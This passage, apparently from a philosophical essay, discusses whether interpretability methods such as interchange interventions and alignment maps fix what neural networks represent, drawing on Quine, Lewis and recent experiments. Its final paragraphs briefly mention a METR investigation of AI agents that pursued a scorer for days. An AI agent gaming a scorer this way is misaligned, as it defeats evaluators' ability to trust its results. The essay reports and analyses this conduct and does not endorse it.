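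One of the networks calculated "exclusive or" (XOR). It received two inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network can calculate XOR in more than one way. It might compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first is true and the second false. Or it might compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true.

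To test whether some neurons hold an intermediate result, such as "at least one input is 1", researchers use an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where the result is true, and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run it again on 0 and 0, where the result is false, but replace their activations with the recorded ones.
3. Work out what the proposed calculation would output after the same change. At least one input now counts as 1, and it is still false that both are, so the output should be 1.
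4. Check whether the network outputs 1 as well.

The proportion of such changes for which the network and the proposed calculation agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score is 100%.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate calculations for the XOR network, and each achieved a perfect score at several places in the network. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for small parts of the network that could do the whole job alone and then asking what the neurons in those parts calculated. They found many such parts, each with several interpretations that passed the test. The researchers counted two explanations as incompatible if both were meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but disagreed about the calculation or where it took place.

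This result parallels Quine's claim that translation would remain undetermined even if we knew every physical truth. The researchers knew every weight and activation in the network, and their tests still didn't single out one explanation. But XOR has only four possible combinations of inputs, so different explanations can easily pass, and the tests may also be too weak. Méloux and colleagues discuss using stricter criteria or requiring an explanation to satisfy several kinds of test. They also suggest that we might not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control what the network does.

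### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interpreters of larger networks can't assume that each intermediate result has its own neurons. The network may spread the result across a whole layer. They therefore use an alignment map, a rule φ that turns the activations h of a layer into an equally long list of new numbers, φ(h). The rule is one-to-one, so it has an inverse, φ⁻¹, that turns the new numbers back into activations. The test then works as follows:

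1. Apply φ to the layer's activations.
2. Choose the new numbers that supposedly hold the intermediate result, and replace them with their values from a different input.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the altered list back into activations.
4. Let the network continue from there, and see whether its output matches that of the proposed algorithm.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any one-to-one rule, then under certain assumptions any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so that a layer keeps all the information about the input. Another is that, for each possible output, some activations of the layer would produce it.

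The two maps of one country show why this happens. If you can only rotate and stretch one map, you can line up its towns with those on the other only if both maps arrange them similarly. But if you can move each dot wherever you like, you can make any two maps with the same number of towns match, so the match tells you nothing about the country.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with random, untrained weights. With flexible maps, they achieved more than 80% accuracy on a task about whether pairs of items are equal. With untrained language models, they reached 100% on a task that requires finding the right name to complete a sentence, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models couldn't do this task themselves, but the score depends on what a network outputs after the intervention, and a flexible enough map can find activations that produce the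 required name.

An alignment map resembles a proxy function in that both are one-to-one and both offset one change with another. An alignment map can describe activations in a very strange way because its inverse restores them before the network continues.

But alignment maps and proxy functions change different things. Changing the alignment map changes which internal states we say carry out each step of an algorithm, so two maps can give conflicting accounts of how the network works. A proxy function keeps the same account and changes only which objects the states are about. Even if researchers proved that a network used one particular algorithm, with a step that represented whether a rabbit was nearby, a Quinean could still ask whether that step was about rabbits or their complements.

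Evidence can also count against an alignment map in a way that it can't count against a proxy function, which fits every new sentence automatically. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but a map that researchers have fitted to one set of examples may fail on new ones. Researchers can also test a method on untrained networks. If it finds an algorithm in an untrained network as easily as in a trained one, it isn't detecting anything the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training makes a real change that simple maps can detect.

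### Simple maps and natural classes

Allowing only linear maps resembles Lewis's preference for natural classes. Too many interpretations fit the data, so both approaches favour some over others before checking how well they fit. Critics can ask why the interpretations that either approach favours should be the true ones.

There is a fairly good reason to use linear maps to read information from a network's activations. A layer usually begins by multiplying the activations it receives by weights and adding up the results, which is a linear operation, so it can directly use information that lies along a direction in the space of activations. If extracting the information takes a very complicated rule, the rest of the network probably can't extract it either, and the rule may be computing what we wanted to attribute to the network. This is like Williams's defence of naturalness, which also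 appealed to what a thinker can use to explain and predict things.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem, because networks are not linear throughout, and some researchers have found that networks store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which linear maps alone may miss some of what a network represents, but allowing every map lets us find whatever we like. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Simple maps also don't guarantee a unique result, since Méloux's team found competing explanations even when they matched each intermediate result directly with a group of neurons.

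The rhyming experiment doesn't depend on such complicated maps. The researchers suppressed a feature for "rabbit" or added one for "green", and the model's own calculations then produced new endings. A different account of the features might explain the same changes, but it would also have to predict the new endings, which is much harder than fitting text the model has already written.

### What the evidence means on each view

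Quine could accept most of what METR's investigators concluded, because they found a good way to describe what the agents were disposed to do, in words that we take at face value. He could also accept that the rhyming experiment explains how a model comes to write "rabbit". But he would compare the network's activations to the branches inside a trimmed bush and deny that the activations determine what the word refers to. On his view, Chalmers's thought log would be another translation manual, and a log that listed goals about the complements of things could be just as correct, though less convenient.

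An intentionalist who thinks that models have intentions can use the same evidence to answer questions about speaker's reference. When GPT-4 invented the name "Marion Starlight", the facts it gave and its later answers might have fit different people. If researchers found that a feature for Robespierre was active before the model wrote the name, and that replacing it with one for Danton changed the facts that followed, this would be good evidence that the model had Robespierre in mind. The intentionalist would still have to explain what makes the feature about Robespierre, as she must for human intentions, and access to the network's activations doesn't explain that.

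Others deny that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, think that any beliefs a model has are about which tokens occur together. They can treat the early "rabbit" feature as part of a calculation about tokens. This fits the experiment well, since the model was choosing a word for its sound. The Othello network is harder for them to explain. It received only lists of moves, but it apparently represented the board and used that representation to choose its moves. They could reply that representing a board isn't the same as believing something about it. Chalmers instead speaks of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat has a goal, and investigators can ask what an agent was trying to do without first deciding whether it can really try.

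If determinate content depends on consciousness, as Horgan and Graham held, none of these experiments can show that a model means anything definite. Two systems might plan the same rhyme through the same calculations, but only a conscious one would determinately be thinking of rabbits. We would first need to know whether the model was conscious, which Chalmers thinks is much harder to establish from its computations than its goals are. Someone who holds this view can still use METR's explanation to predict what similar agents will do. But she would have to say that the agents pursued the scorer for days, and wrote thousands of messages about it, without any of their states being determinately about the scorer.
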